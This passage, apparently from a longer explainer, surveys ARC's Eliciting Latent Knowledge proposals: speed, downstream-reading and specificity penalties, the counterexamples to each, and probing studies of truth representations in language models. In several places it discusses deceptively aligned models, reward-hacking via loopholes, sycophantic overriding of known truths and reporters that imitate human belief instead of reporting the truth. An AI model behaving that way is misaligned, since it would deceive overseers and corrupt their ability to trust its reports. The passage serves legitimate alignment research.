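An honest reporter may never be the very fastest, because a reporter can nearly always save a little time by guessing. ARC would accept a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter translates when inference would take a lot of computation and uses shortcuts elsewhere. This reporter would still give some bad answers, but training would have had to discover how to translate, and the translator would exist somewhere inside the reporter. Christiano and colleagues think this would deal with the hardest part of the problem, which is finding any task for which direct translation is the right solution.

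People would then have to extract the translator. If they knew the shortcuts in advance, they could search for a component that scores well when combined with them, then use that component alone. But they generally won't know the shortcuts, because the best ones depend on the predictor and the data. ARC suggests using imitative generalization, so that the search produces both the translator and the shortcuts in a form people can use. This may be less efficient than letting a network learn the shortcuts in its own way. ARC thought it had a less than 50 per cent chance of improving its penalties enough to force bad reporters to rely on translation, even with consistency checks added.

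### The speed prior

Many researchers discuss the same idea under the name "speed prior". A prior gives each candidate program a probability before any data arrive, and a penalty in training plays a similar role. Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the original Speed Prior in 2002. In the version that *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) gives, a program of *n* bits that produces its output in *t* steps contributes

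2^−(2n + log₂ t) = 1 / (t × 4ⁿ).

Under the speed prior, doubling a program's running time halves its weight, while adding one bit to its length divides its weight by four. The prior is therefore very sensitive to length, despite its name. ARC's penalty is proportional to running time and ignores length.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), a reply to ARC, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses "speed prior" to mean any preference for less computation. That might mean fewer steps on a Turing machine (a simple formal model of a computer), fewer logic gates in a circuit, or less circuit depth (the length of the longest path through the circuit). He asks whether such a preference would favour good models over bad ones, whether it would be practical to implement, and whether the resulting models would generalize well enough to compete.

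On ELK, Hubinger grants that some speed prior might favour the translator, but considers the argument fragile. A strong enough penalty on steps or depth, he argues, just produces a lookup table that stores the training answers. To prevent this, one has to penalize length as well, and then a long translator is again at a disadvantage. He had found many extra terms that helped the translator, but none that worked without a simplicity term. (Several later proposals join speed and simplicity.)

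One commenter replied that a lookup table with *n* entries needs a depth of about log *n*, so a function that needs only constant depth, such as returning the last bit of a number, is faster. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks need more depth than the table does. The commenter also proposed penalizing the wires between gates. In three-dimensional space, the volume that a signal can reach in time *t* grows as *t*³, so looking up one of *n* entries takes time proportional to the cube root of *n*, which makes giant tables slow. Hubinger thought this looked like a penalty on circuit size. The commenter disagreed, because the wire penalty would favor a circuit with N gates and depth D over one with N − 1 gates and depth 10D.

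In ARC's own example, it matters a great deal whether the penalty measures total operations or circuit depth. Reading 10¹³ nodes takes at least 10¹³ operations, but two-input gates can combine 10¹³ values in 44 layers. ARC's counterexample is therefore weaker under a depth penalty, which is small for translation from a giant predictor provided that the work on each node can happen in parallel. But the penalty is also small for a table of training answers, which makes Hubinger's objection more serious.

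Hubinger also considers whether a speed penalty could help outside ELK, by selecting against deceptively aligned models. Such a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. It has to work out both how to do the task and why doing it serves that goal, which takes extra time. But the honest model may have to be so much longer that the time it saves doesn't make up for the added length, and a deceptive model with memory can work out its strategy once and look it up afterwards. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) argues for favouring fast programs. According to the 2022 survey, the paper recommends penalizing average time instead of maximum time, because a limit on the maximum leaves spare computation on easy inputs. The same reasoning applies to a reporter, which could use the spare time to simulate a human.

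Another problem arises if the model itself searches for algorithms. The fastest search will probably return the algorithm that is easiest to find, which may not be the fastest to run. Training might then select a fast searcher that picks a human simulator. The survey uses "forwarding" to mean passing the preference for fast algorithms on to the inner search, and treats this as the central difficulty. Hubinger replies that simplicity priors may have the same weakness, since the simplest search need not look for the simplest algorithm.

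His last argument for a speed prior is that the brain has plenty of memory but does serial computation slowly, so evolution seems to have favoured speed. This is some evidence that a speed prior can produce capable systems. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because human values may depend on other things that evolution built in.

### What speed costs

Hubinger's clearest example of the drawback of penalizing computation time involves spheres bouncing in a box. If each sphere hits only its neighbours during training, the fastest model checks only for those collisions, and it fails once the spheres mix. The simplest model applies one rule to every pair, so it keeps working. A more varied training set would help, and a model trained with a penalty on circuit size should at least generalize to new positions within a region.

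Another of Hubinger's arguments uses double descent, the finding that test performance often gets worse as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then improves again as the network grows further. If smaller networks are faster, a speed prior picks one that can just fit the data, where test performance is worst. He replies that depth might be a better measure of speed, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. A commenter similarly objected that double descent experiments usually vary width, which hardly changes how long a network takes to run.

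He also points out that quantum mechanics is short to write down but very slow to simulate, so a simplicity prior would do much better than a speed prior at finding the laws of physics. But brains and other systems that evolved to save energy may be easier to model with a preference for speed.

The arguments from double descent and physics are weaker against ARC's proposal than against speed priors in general, because ARC penalizes only the reporter's computation time and lets the predictor be as slow as it needs to be. The example of the spheres still applies, since a reporter can also learn a shortcut that works only on its training questions.

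Turing-machine time does not define a usable probability distribution by itself, so a speed prior based on it must also include something like length, and its designer must choose how much weight to give each. Circuit size avoids this choice because counting gates also measures length to some extent. Hubinger saw no particular reason to think that circuit size's balance would suit ELK, and no strong reason to think it wouldn't. He was sceptical that a speed prior could solve safety problems alone, but he expected a move towards speed to make models somewhat safer, though possibly less competitive.

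Circuit size is also hard to minimize directly, but later theory suggests an indirect way. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to that of the layer before. It proves that, for functions that are hard enough to approximate, minimizing a certain weighted sum of the parameters nearly minimizes circuit size. However, the resulting circuit's size may be as large as the square of the smallest possible size, or a trillion gates where a million would do. This guarantee therefore can't separate two reporters whose sizes differ by less than that.

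A penalty on weights can act differently in another architecture. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers looped networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. The smallest weight norm that can compute a function in such a network grows in proportion to K / log₂ K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the function. Because this formula does not include running time, weight decay in a looped reporter would act as another complexity penalty, and ARC would still need a separate penalty for each pass through the loop.

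### Equally accurate solutions with different costs

Recent experiments test a more basic assumption, that when two solutions are equally accurate, the amount of computation each needs predicts which generalizes better. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. The networks had two attention layers, which let each position draw on information from others, although one is enough for the task. All the networks learned to sort perfectly, but when the researchers removed the second attention layer, some still did and the others almost always failed, so the networks had learned two different methods.

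The method that needed only one attention layer failed on longer lists, while the two-layer method sorted them almost perfectly. Longer lists have more numbers close together, and the one-layer networks could not sort runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists. Such runs were so rare in training that the weakness didn't show. Penalizing computation would have favored the method that generalized worse. When the task was finding the smallest number in a list, however, the one-layer method generalized better.

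Gatmiry and colleagues could also control which method the networks learned without using a penalty. When both layers' weights started at the same scale, 0.01, 26 per cent of networks used the second layer. Raising the second layer's initial scale to 0.013 made every network use it, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 meant that none did. These results fit an argument by one of Hubinger's commenters that the prior that matters most is how likely a circuit is at random initialization. The method also depended on the difficulty of the problem. Nearly all networks used one layer when the numbers ran up to 64, but most used both when they ran up to 512. This gives some support to ARC's idea that harder training problems can change which solution a network learns.

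Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, put a price on computation directly. They trained more than a thousand image classifiers with up to 48 channels per layer, six layers and five recurrent steps, using

loss = task loss + λ_b × breadth + λ_d × depth + λ_t × time.

Shallow networks made a consistent set of mistakes that differed from those of deep networks. Changing the strength of the time penalty had little effect on which mistakes the networks made, which suggests that extra steps mostly refined the same method. For ELK, this favours penalizing depth over penalizing the number of steps. The evidence is indirect, however, because the networks also differed in accuracy, and the time penalty measured how much the final answer relied on later steps, not how much computation the network saved.

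Penalizing computation time may also limit what a model can learn. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares networks that decide whether one point in a graph can be reached from another, after training on paths of one to five steps. A recurrent network with a "ponder cost", a penalty on the number of computation steps it takes, solved at least 96 per cent of six-step problems but fell to chance on eight-step problems, which the paper's own recurrent model could still solve. The two models differed in other ways, so the penalty may not be the cause. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) likewise finds that models trained with more loops do better on problems harder than any in training.

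Language models sometimes need less computation to cheat than to solve a problem honestly. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how early in its written reasoning a model has enough to earn its reward. Models that exploited a loophole, such as an answer hidden in a problem's ID number, reached that point sooner than models that solved the problem. The researchers could use this difference to catch cheating that monitors missed when reading the reasoning. A penalty on reasoning time would have favoured the cheating models.

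## Penalizing reliance on the predictor's late computations

A penalty on the reporter's own running time doesn't count what the reporter reads from the predictor. ARC's next proposal penalizes this reading, with a larger penalty for anything the predictor computes late.

A predictor computes the predicted video last, because no further computation is needed after that. ARC calls variables near the end of the computation downstream, and earlier ones upstream. An honest reporter should not need to rely much on the video, because it can get the diamond's location from the predictor's earlier computations. A human simulator does need the video, so a reporter that relies on it may be a human simulator.

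### Charging for what the reporter reads

Christiano and colleagues let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read (activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). For each question, the reporter then pays

penalty = computation needed to produce the activations it reads + the reporter's own computation.

In their example, a robber puts up a fake screen showing the diamond on its pedestal, steals the diamond behind it and leaves. Much later the screen rips, and anyone watching the video can see that there was a theft. Suppose that the theft happens at step 20, the screen rips at step 80 and the video ends at step 100. Suppose also that the predictor works forwards in time at a cost of 10 units per step, that translation costs 150 units and that human inference costs 50. (All these numbers are invented.)

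| Reporter | Predictor's computation | Reporter's own computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, reads up to step 20 | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Human simulator, reads the finished video | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Human simulator, reads only the inputs and works out the video itself | 0 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

The direct translator has the lowest penalty when the penalty counts both the reporter's own computation and the predictor's computation that the reporter relies on, but not when it counts only one. If only the reporter's computation counts, the simulator that reads the finished video has the lowest penalty, at 50 units. If only the predictor's computation counts, the simulator that reads only the inputs has the lowest penalty, at 0, because it can repeat all the predictor's work without being penalized.

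The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator has to read further, because what a person will believe depends on whether the screen rips. A bigger predictor no longer favours the simulator as it did under the plain time penalty, because it now raises the simulator's penalty too. If each step added 1,000 units to the penalty instead of 10, reading would add 20,000 units for the translator and 100,000 for the simulator. Translation could then add 80,000 units before the translator lost.

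ARC's pseudocode achieves the same thing with a single charge. A predictor that samples one possible course of events uses random numbers, or noise. One number might determine whether the robber brings a screen, and another whether the screen rips. Once the noise is fixed, everything else follows by computation:

*z* = *f*(*ε*, first part of the video, actions)

Here *ε* is the noise and *z* is the predictor's full picture of events. The reporter receives *ε*, the first part of the video and the actions, but not *z*, and it pays for its running time. If it wants a downstream variable, it has to compute all the intermediate ones first, so the cost of reading late variables is already included. (In the printed code, one line still passes *z* to the reporter, evidently by mistake. The code also doesn't give the reporter the predictor's parameters, so a working version would need some way for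 the reporter to run parts of the predictor instead of learning them again.)

### The robber who tampers first

In the example of the fake screen, the truth becomes clear before the person's belief does. The counterexample reverses this order:

1. At step 10, a very competent robber tampers with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. No person will ever notice. The robber may or may not go on to steal the diamond, but it is already certain that people will believe it is safe.
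2. At step 50, the robber, who was willing to steal only if nobody could detect it, takes the diamond. Only now is the true answer certain.
3. At step 100, the video ends, still showing a diamond.

Penalizing a reporter for everything it reads favors starting at the beginning and stopping early, once a better answer no longer justifies the penalty for reading further. The reporter can also look for an argument that settles the question from what it has read so far, perhaps by running a faster and rougher simulation of the rest. With a huge predictor, even unpromising searches are worthwhile. If reading on would add a million units to the penalty, a search with a one in a hundred chance of making this unnecessary is worth a penalty of up to 10,000 units.

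ARC wants the reporter to say that the diamond is in the room only when it finds an argument that the diamond really is there. But the reporter could use a looser rule and say so when it finds an argument either that the diamond will be there or that a person will believe it is. In training, where the labels are correct, both rules give the right answers. The looser rule has more ways to stop, so it sometimes stops sooner. If this saves computation on even a few training examples, the looser rule receives a lower penalty. For instance, a robber might fake the feed and then decide not to steal the diamond. The person marks the diamond as safe and happens to be right, and the looser rule reached that answer at step 10.

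When the robber does steal the diamond, the reporter with the looser rule reads up to step 10 and wrongly answers that the diamond is safe. In the units of the table, its penalty is 100 for reading and perhaps 200 for its search, while the honest reporter's is 500 for reading and 150 for translation. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could use an even quicker rule, answering "yes" as soon as a person is very unlikely to become confident that the diamond is gone.

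The counterexample doesn't depend on an unusual robber, because the SmartVault itself could tamper with the camera first.

This failure is milder than the complexity penalty's. Half of the looser rule is to look for evidence that the diamond is really there, so the bad reporter still has to be able to translate. ARC included the noise version of the late-computation penalty among the first it would try if it had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice.

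### Limiting how many activations a reporter may read

Six winners of ARC's 2022 contest, including Jacob Hilton and Holden Karnofsky, proposed limiting how much of the predictor a reporter may use, instead of penalizing it for reading later computations. A human simulator needs enough of the observations to work out what a person would think, while a translator might need only a few intermediate results.

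The most flexible version lets the reporter choose which activations to read as it runs and penalizes it for each one. The robber who tampers with the camera first is a counterexample to this version too. A single activation might record that the camera now shows a loop, and the reporter could predict what people will believe from that alone, while locating the diamond might require reading thousands.

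Some entrants added a reconstructor, a second model that predicts the observations from the same activations the reporter receives. The reporter is penalized if those predictions are accurate. But a reporter may be able to predict what people will believe from activations that reveal little about the video. For example, an activation might show that nothing on camera will alarm anyone, without showing what the camera will record. According to the Alignment Research Center, using the activations that reveal a person's belief will sometimes lead to a lower penalty than using those that reveal the truth.

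One could instead fix a small set of activations for each question in advance, so that the reporter cannot stop early when it finds convenient evidence. This would suit a predictor that simulates the Game of Life, where the cells around one place at one time are enough to answer a question about that place. But another predictor might keep a list of statements in an internal language and add to it as it infers new ones. The diamond's location could then be the fourth entry or the four-thousandth, depending on what the predictor had inferred first. A reporter limited to fixed entries could not answer most questions, and letting it search the list would recreate the first version, with the same counterexample.

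The last version gives each of many reporters a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. This fails if translation needs far more activations than simulation does. Suppose that a translator needs a million particular activations and a simulator needs a thousand others. For a reasonable share of subsets to allow translation, the trainers must keep nearly everything. If they drop each activation with a probability of one in a million, then

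- chance that a subset allows translation: (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%
- chance that it allows simulation: (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000 ≈ 99.9%

Of a thousand reporters, about 370 could translate, and on average fewer than one of those would be unable to simulate a human. Dropping activations in correlated patterns might improve these odds, but ARC expected the same counterexamples to apply. (Another entry in the contest, compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, has a different weakness.)

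### Probing language models layer by layer

ARC compared its downstream penalty to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a network and preferring the heads that branch off early. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models using probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that represent the truth internally but sometimes output something else, then tested which layers' probes still gave the true answer.

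They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They then trained linear probes on every layer using Alice's examples and tested them on Bob's. A probe could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's answer, because these are the same in Alice's examples. They can differ in Bob's examples, so testing the probe there shows which one it learned to predict.

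Early layers carried little useful information. Probes on middle layers usually continued to report the truth in Bob's examples, while some probes on later layers switched to the model's false answer. To choose a layer without looking at Bob's examples, Mallen and colleagues used a rule they call the Earliest Informative Layer. It relies on AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rule picks the first layer *l* where

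AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC of any layer − 0.5).

If the best layer scores 0.90 on Alice's examples, for instance, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88.

The best probing method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In the hardest test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75 per cent of the gap. For Mistral 7B, the average recovery across probing methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent when the questions were worded in many styles instead of one.

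The late layers contain both the truth and the answer the model is about to give, and a probe trained on Alice's examples may pick up either. A probe trained on the final layer with correct labels for Bob's examples scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. This supports ARC's reason for preferring upstream variables, but it doesn't test the counterexample. A human simulator in ELK fits all of its training data, while a probe that learned Bob's rule could not, because Alice's labels contradict Bob's mistakes.

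Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a related pattern without training probes. They gave 11 language models a series of worked examples before each question, with either correct labels or consistently wrong ones. For instance, every positive review might have the label "negative". They then used the "logit lens", which takes the state *h* of an intermediate layer and applies the calculation that normally turns the last layer's state into word scores:

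scores at layer *l* = *W* × LayerNorm(*h* at layer *l*)

The result shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. Accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples in the early layers, then diverged sharply at a "critical layer". For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets. After that, the wrong examples made the answers steadily worse.

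Halawi and colleagues then removed the late layers. With wrong examples, GPT-J's average accuracy over 14 datasets rose from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent, while with correct examples it fell only from 65.5 to 64.0. The improvement was much smaller for GPT2-XL (42.0 to 44.6 per cent) and GPT-NeoX (45.2 to 46.1). In GPT-J, the harm from wrong examples came mostly from the late attention layers. Some of their attention heads (the separate units within a layer) attended to earlier examples of the same class and copied their wrong labels. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples.

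The logit lens is a stricter test than a probe because a probe can find information that the model never uses, while a correct answer under the logit lens lies along a direction that the model later uses to produce its output. But stopping at an earlier layer also helped on most datasets when the examples were correct, so the late layers can make answers worse even when there is no false label to copy.

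### Where later work finds the truth

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 still often find truth represented in the middle layers of a network, but they give less support to a general preference for early layers. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probes that separate true statements from false ones are most accurate in the middle layers for every model and dataset tested. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a probe on every layer of four models with two to nine billion parameters and found that the best layer depends on the question.

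Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes on layers 4 to 10 labelled nearly all the true ones false and the false ones true. They had learned something closer to whether the city and country go together. Probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones only in the middle layers.

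This is a problem for any rule that prefers the earliest layer that fits the training data. If the training set contained only plain statements, the Earliest Informative Layer would be around layer 4, where the probe fails on negations. Adding negated statements would fix this error, but in ELK people can't supply correct labels for every kind of case where an early shortcut might fail.

Probes also need later layers for harder questions. For one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", probes on the same model scored only about 0.65 at layer 12 but did well by layer 25. Questions that required counting several cities also became readable late, and probes trained on simple facts did badly on them. This fits ARC's picture of a predictor that has to work something out before a reporter can read it. A strong penalty for reading late layers could therefore lead a reporter to guess on the questions that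 take the most work.

*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages the outputs of probes on different layers, instead of choosing one layer, to predict before a model answers whether its answer will be truthful. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, this method had the highest AUROC of those compared. If useful evidence is spread across the network, penalizing the late layers discards some of it.

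Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed no clear preference in the first ten layers. Without the user's opinion, the model developed a preference for the correct answer in later layers. With it, the model moved towards the user's answer around layers 16 to 19 and never strongly preferred the correct one, so stopping at an earlier layer would not have given a confident true answer.

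The model may still have detected the error. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that many of the same attention heads respond to a false statement on its own and to a user's false belief. Switching off these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreeing with users' errors from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69 to 70 per cent). But the order of events was less clear in larger models. The signal's excess in the middle layers, measured with the logit lens, shrank from 127 per cent in Gemma-2-2B to nothing in Llama-3.1-70B. A method that looks for the truth just before a late override may therefore have less signal to detect in larger models.

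When a model lies on instruction, the lie can also begin well before the last layers. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) traced lying in Qwen2.5-7B to layers 13 to 23 by disabling parts of the model. This was somewhat later than in the Llama model it studied. These layers overlap with the middle layers where probes often detect truth best, so there is no clean boundary between early layers that represent the truth and late layers that produce the lie.

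Fairly late layers can also continue to represent a claim as false while the model asserts it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, including a Darwin character who believes in the luminiferous aether. They used probes at layer 56 to score claims on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. For false claims the character would have believed, the training raised the score by only 0.05. However, the probes were applied while the model processed each claim, not while it composed its answer, when a late probe is most likely to pick up the coming output.

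A different kind of training changed the representation itself. Sturgeon and colleagues induced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly much more widely. False claims excusing or denying historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the direction that separated true from false at layer 56 also turned. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 would mean no change. The researchers therefore trained new probes for the altered model, which they could do because they had statements already labelled true or false.

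## Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

The penalties so far measure a reporter's length, its running time, or the computation it relies on. A direct translator can score worse than other reporters under a complexity penalty because a large predictor may need a long dictionary. But that dictionary also contains a lot of information about the predictor, and ARC's next penalty counts this in the translator's favor.

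### Making honest answers pay for themselves

The idea comes from a proposal Christiano published in 2021, before the ELK report, about an AI that could imitate people's answers by reusing the description of people it already contained. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Hubinger explains how imitation differs from honest answering, using a model that makes logical deductions from its picture of the world. To imitate, the model searches its deductions for one about what a human would answer to question Q and repeats that answer, so it can treat Q as a meaningless string of characters. To answer honestly, it has to turn Q into a statement about the world, which takes rules for the whole of natural language.

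Those rules largely repeat what the description of people already contains. To avoid this repetition, Christiano proposed specifying the rules of language first and then using them to help specify the people. Requiring people's answers to match the honest answers on the training questions rules out most possible descriptions of people, so picking the right one from the remainder takes fewer bits.

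He gave the model two output components, or heads, one honest and one imitating, and imagined building it like this:

1. Draw both heads at random, along with a part of the world model that doesn't describe people. Simpler options are more likely.
2. Draw the rest of the world model at random, and redraw it until the two heads agree on every training question.
3. Keep the finished model if it fits the training data. Otherwise start again.

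(The random draws are only a way of working out which models training would favour. Real training would use gradient descent.)

In Christiano's example, the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion. The honest head takes 10,000 bits and the imitating head takes 1,000. An ordinary simplicity penalty therefore favors imitation, at N + 1,000 bits, over honesty, at N + 10,000. A model with both heads takes N + 11,000. But if only one in 2^10,000 descriptions of people makes the heads agree, requiring agreement subtracts 10,000 bits from that total, leaving N + 1,000, the same as for imitation.

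Scherlis gives the general rule in *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (2022). If *a* is what the procedure draws first, *b* is what it draws second, and G is the condition that *b* has to meet, then

new probability of (*a*, *b*) = old probability of (*a*, *b*) / probability of G given *a*.

The harder the condition is to meet, the more the rule raises the probability of a model that meets it. A comment on the post compares this to opening a door. Almost any push opens an unlocked door, but a locked door needs a particular key, so we can infer much more about how someone opened the locked one.

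Even if everything works, the honest model only ties with the imitator. Christiano hoped to break the tie by adding training cases in which ordinary human answers are wrong and a more careful process, perhaps with AI assistants, finds the right ones. An imitator would then have to describe the careful process, which he supposed would take 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. He called the assumptions behind this step somewhat heroic.

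### Other ways to get the same saving

Hubinger found several dishonest models that could save as many bits. They can do this because a model can impose any condition on the part drawn second.

For example, an imitating model could leave its whole world model to the second draw and require only that deductions from it never contradict each other. This requirement excludes most world models, so it saves many bits. An honest model could require both this consistency and agreement between the heads, but the two savings might overlap. If consistent world models already tend to contain people who use language correctly, then requiring agreement saves few additional bits, not enough to offset those needed to specify the honest head.

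A stronger condition is that the model can predict one part of each training example from the other. A world model that meets this condition must already contain most of the information about how people talk, so agreement can save almost no additional information. Hubinger thought this was probably the most serious problem with the original proposal, and tried to fix it by applying the conditions to all possible inputs instead of just the training data. An imitator would then have to specify which inputs are real to get the same saving, and specifying them may take about as much information as the world model itself.

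Under the revised proposal, the model needs a test for whether a person should understand the question, because the honest answer and the human answer ought to differ on inputs beyond human understanding. If the test uses the model's own description of people, then a description of people with "rocks for brains", who understand nothing, meets the condition automatically, because the heads never have to agree. The saving is roughly the length of the shortest description of people that meets the condition, so it falls to the very few bits needed to describe people who understand nothing. Hubinger considered this basically fatal to the revised proposal, unless someone could pick out a set of basic questions about the world without referring to a model of people.

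The description of people can also be wrong in a way that keeps complicated situations from arising. Working out what someone would do after living for a million years is hard, so a shorter description might include only people who never choose to live that long, and nothing in the training data would contradict it. Hubinger adapted a fix of Christiano's that gave the intended model a factor-of-two advantage over this strategy, but noted that some cases might need a larger one.

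Another difficulty is that the procedure has to divide the model's parameters between the two draws, and specifying a particular division may take many bits. Christiano's squared-norm penalty favours spreading computation evenly over the parameters, so he put half the world model in each draw. Hubinger suggested networks that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to their size.

Christiano had meanwhile found that the proposal probably fails when the AI and people use different concepts. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021), he notes that the imitating model may need fewer bits to specify the human picture of the world, because the AI's picture describes the same world and both should predict similar observations. He thought the human picture could easily take fewer bits than the honest model's map between the two pictures. People arguably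 form their picture by looking for simple models that predict well, so a preference for simplicity is a good way to find it, but he saw no reason to expect that preference to work as well for finding the map. He also said that the argument felt shaky.

### A dictionary for one predictor

The ELK report applies the same idea to predictors instead of people, penalizing a reporter that works with many of them. To tell whether there is a diamond in the room, a translator might check whether the 38th node in the predictor's network equals the 187th. This only works if those nodes represent what the translator needs them to represent, so many changes to the network would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the video, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents the video in the same way.

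Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a specificity penalty:

penalty = log(number of predictors that the reporter works well with)

A reporter works well with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted video. ARC would penalize reporters that work well with many predictors, in addition to penalizing complexity or computation time.

The formula may look arbitrary, but it follows from measuring the length of a description. Suppose that a predictor takes *p* bits to specify, so there are 2^*p* possible predictors, and that a reporter works with one in every 2^*k* of them. The number it works with is 2^(*p* − *k*), whose logarithm in base 2 is *p* − *k*. Adding the reporter's own length gives

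total = reporter's length + *p* − *k*.

This is the number of bits needed to describe both components by first describing the reporter and then specifying which compatible predictor is the real one. The reporter's parameters define the reporter and also supply *k* bits of the predictor's description.

For example, suppose a predictor is 1,000,000 bits long (all the numbers here are invented). A translator of 25,000 bits might supply 24,500 bits of the predictor's description, for a combined total of 1,000,500. A human simulator of 1,100 bits might supply only 200, the part that concerns how the predictor represents video, for a total of 1,000,900. The penalty would then favor the translator, even though it is more than twenty times as long as the human simulator.

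### Searching for a simpler predictor

ARC's pseudocode estimates how hard it is to find a predictor that a reporter works with, because nobody can count all such predictors. If a predictor needs only 100 particular bits to be compatible with a reporter, every other bit is free to vary, and each free bit doubles the number of compatible predictors. A reporter that works with a very simple predictor therefore works with a great many predictors.

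The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take a candidate predictor and have it predict a video from a real opening scene and plan.
2. Have a person pose a question about the video, and have the reporter answer it from the candidate's internal state.
3. Measure how bad the answer looks to the person, and add the squared norm of the candidate's parameters. Call the result L.
4. Starting from the real predictor, use gradient descent to find an alternative predictor with the lowest possible L.

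The penalty is then

L(real predictor) − L(alternative) + squared norm of the reporter's parameters.

Suppose that L is 1,000 for the real predictor. A human simulator might also work with a much simpler predictor, for which L is 100. If the simulator's own norm is 11, its penalty is 900 + 11 = 911. Any alternative predictor that works with the translator has to preserve all the nodes in the dictionary, so L might fall only to 950. Even if the translator's own norm is 250, its penalty is only 50 + 250 = 300.

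The simplest compatible predictor may be one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens. Both reporters would give dull, plausible answers to questions about such a world, so L for the alternative would be low for both and the penalty wouldn't distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also check conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to stay where it is from one moment to the next. This predictor would fail such checks because it gives nearly every event far too low a probability. They say they don't know how to set up these checks in general, since people's own expectations contain errors.

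The search can also fail to find a simpler predictor that exists. Because it starts from the real predictor, a search that makes no progress returns that same predictor, and the difference between the two values of L is zero. Training could then favour a reporter that makes the search difficult over one that is specific to its predictor. ARC would train one alternative predictor alongside the real one, instead of starting a new search at every step. This saves computation and makes the search harder to obstruct. ARC adds that a real algorithm would probably have to measure how much the reporter helps to describe each step of gradient descent, instead of the finished predictor.

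### A simulator that checks the predictor

Scherlis points out that in the two-headed proposal, part of a flexible model can output nonsense whenever an arbitrary condition fails. ARC's counterexample to the specificity penalty uses the same trick. The bad reporter is a human simulator that also stores a description of one predictor. It answers as a person would if the predictor matches that description, and outputs nonsense otherwise. Since it works with exactly one predictor and log 1 is zero, its specificity penalty is as low as possible.

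The check takes very little time because the reporter can inspect one random part of the predictor before each question instead of the whole predictor, so a penalty on computation time would hardly affect this reporter. If another predictor differs from the expected one in 1 per cent of its parts, the reporter gives nonsense answers to about 1 per cent of questions with one check per question, and to nearly 10 per cent with ten. Christiano and colleagues note that a few checks can easily make this reporter more sensitive to the predictor's details than the translator is.

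A complexity penalty does affect it, because the stored description takes up parameters. Whether the penalty is enough depends on the description's length. The next table repeats the earlier example and adds a predictor that takes only 2,000 bits to describe. The spot-checking simulator needs 50 bits for its checking routine.

| Reporter | Total with a 1,000,000-bit predictor | Total with a 2,000-bit predictor |
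|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000,500 | at least 25,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,000,900 | 2,900 |
| Spot-checking human simulator | 1,001,150 | 3,150 |

The translator still wins with the complex predictor. But with the simple one, the translator can save at most 2,000 bits because there is nothing else to describe, and both simulators easily beat it.

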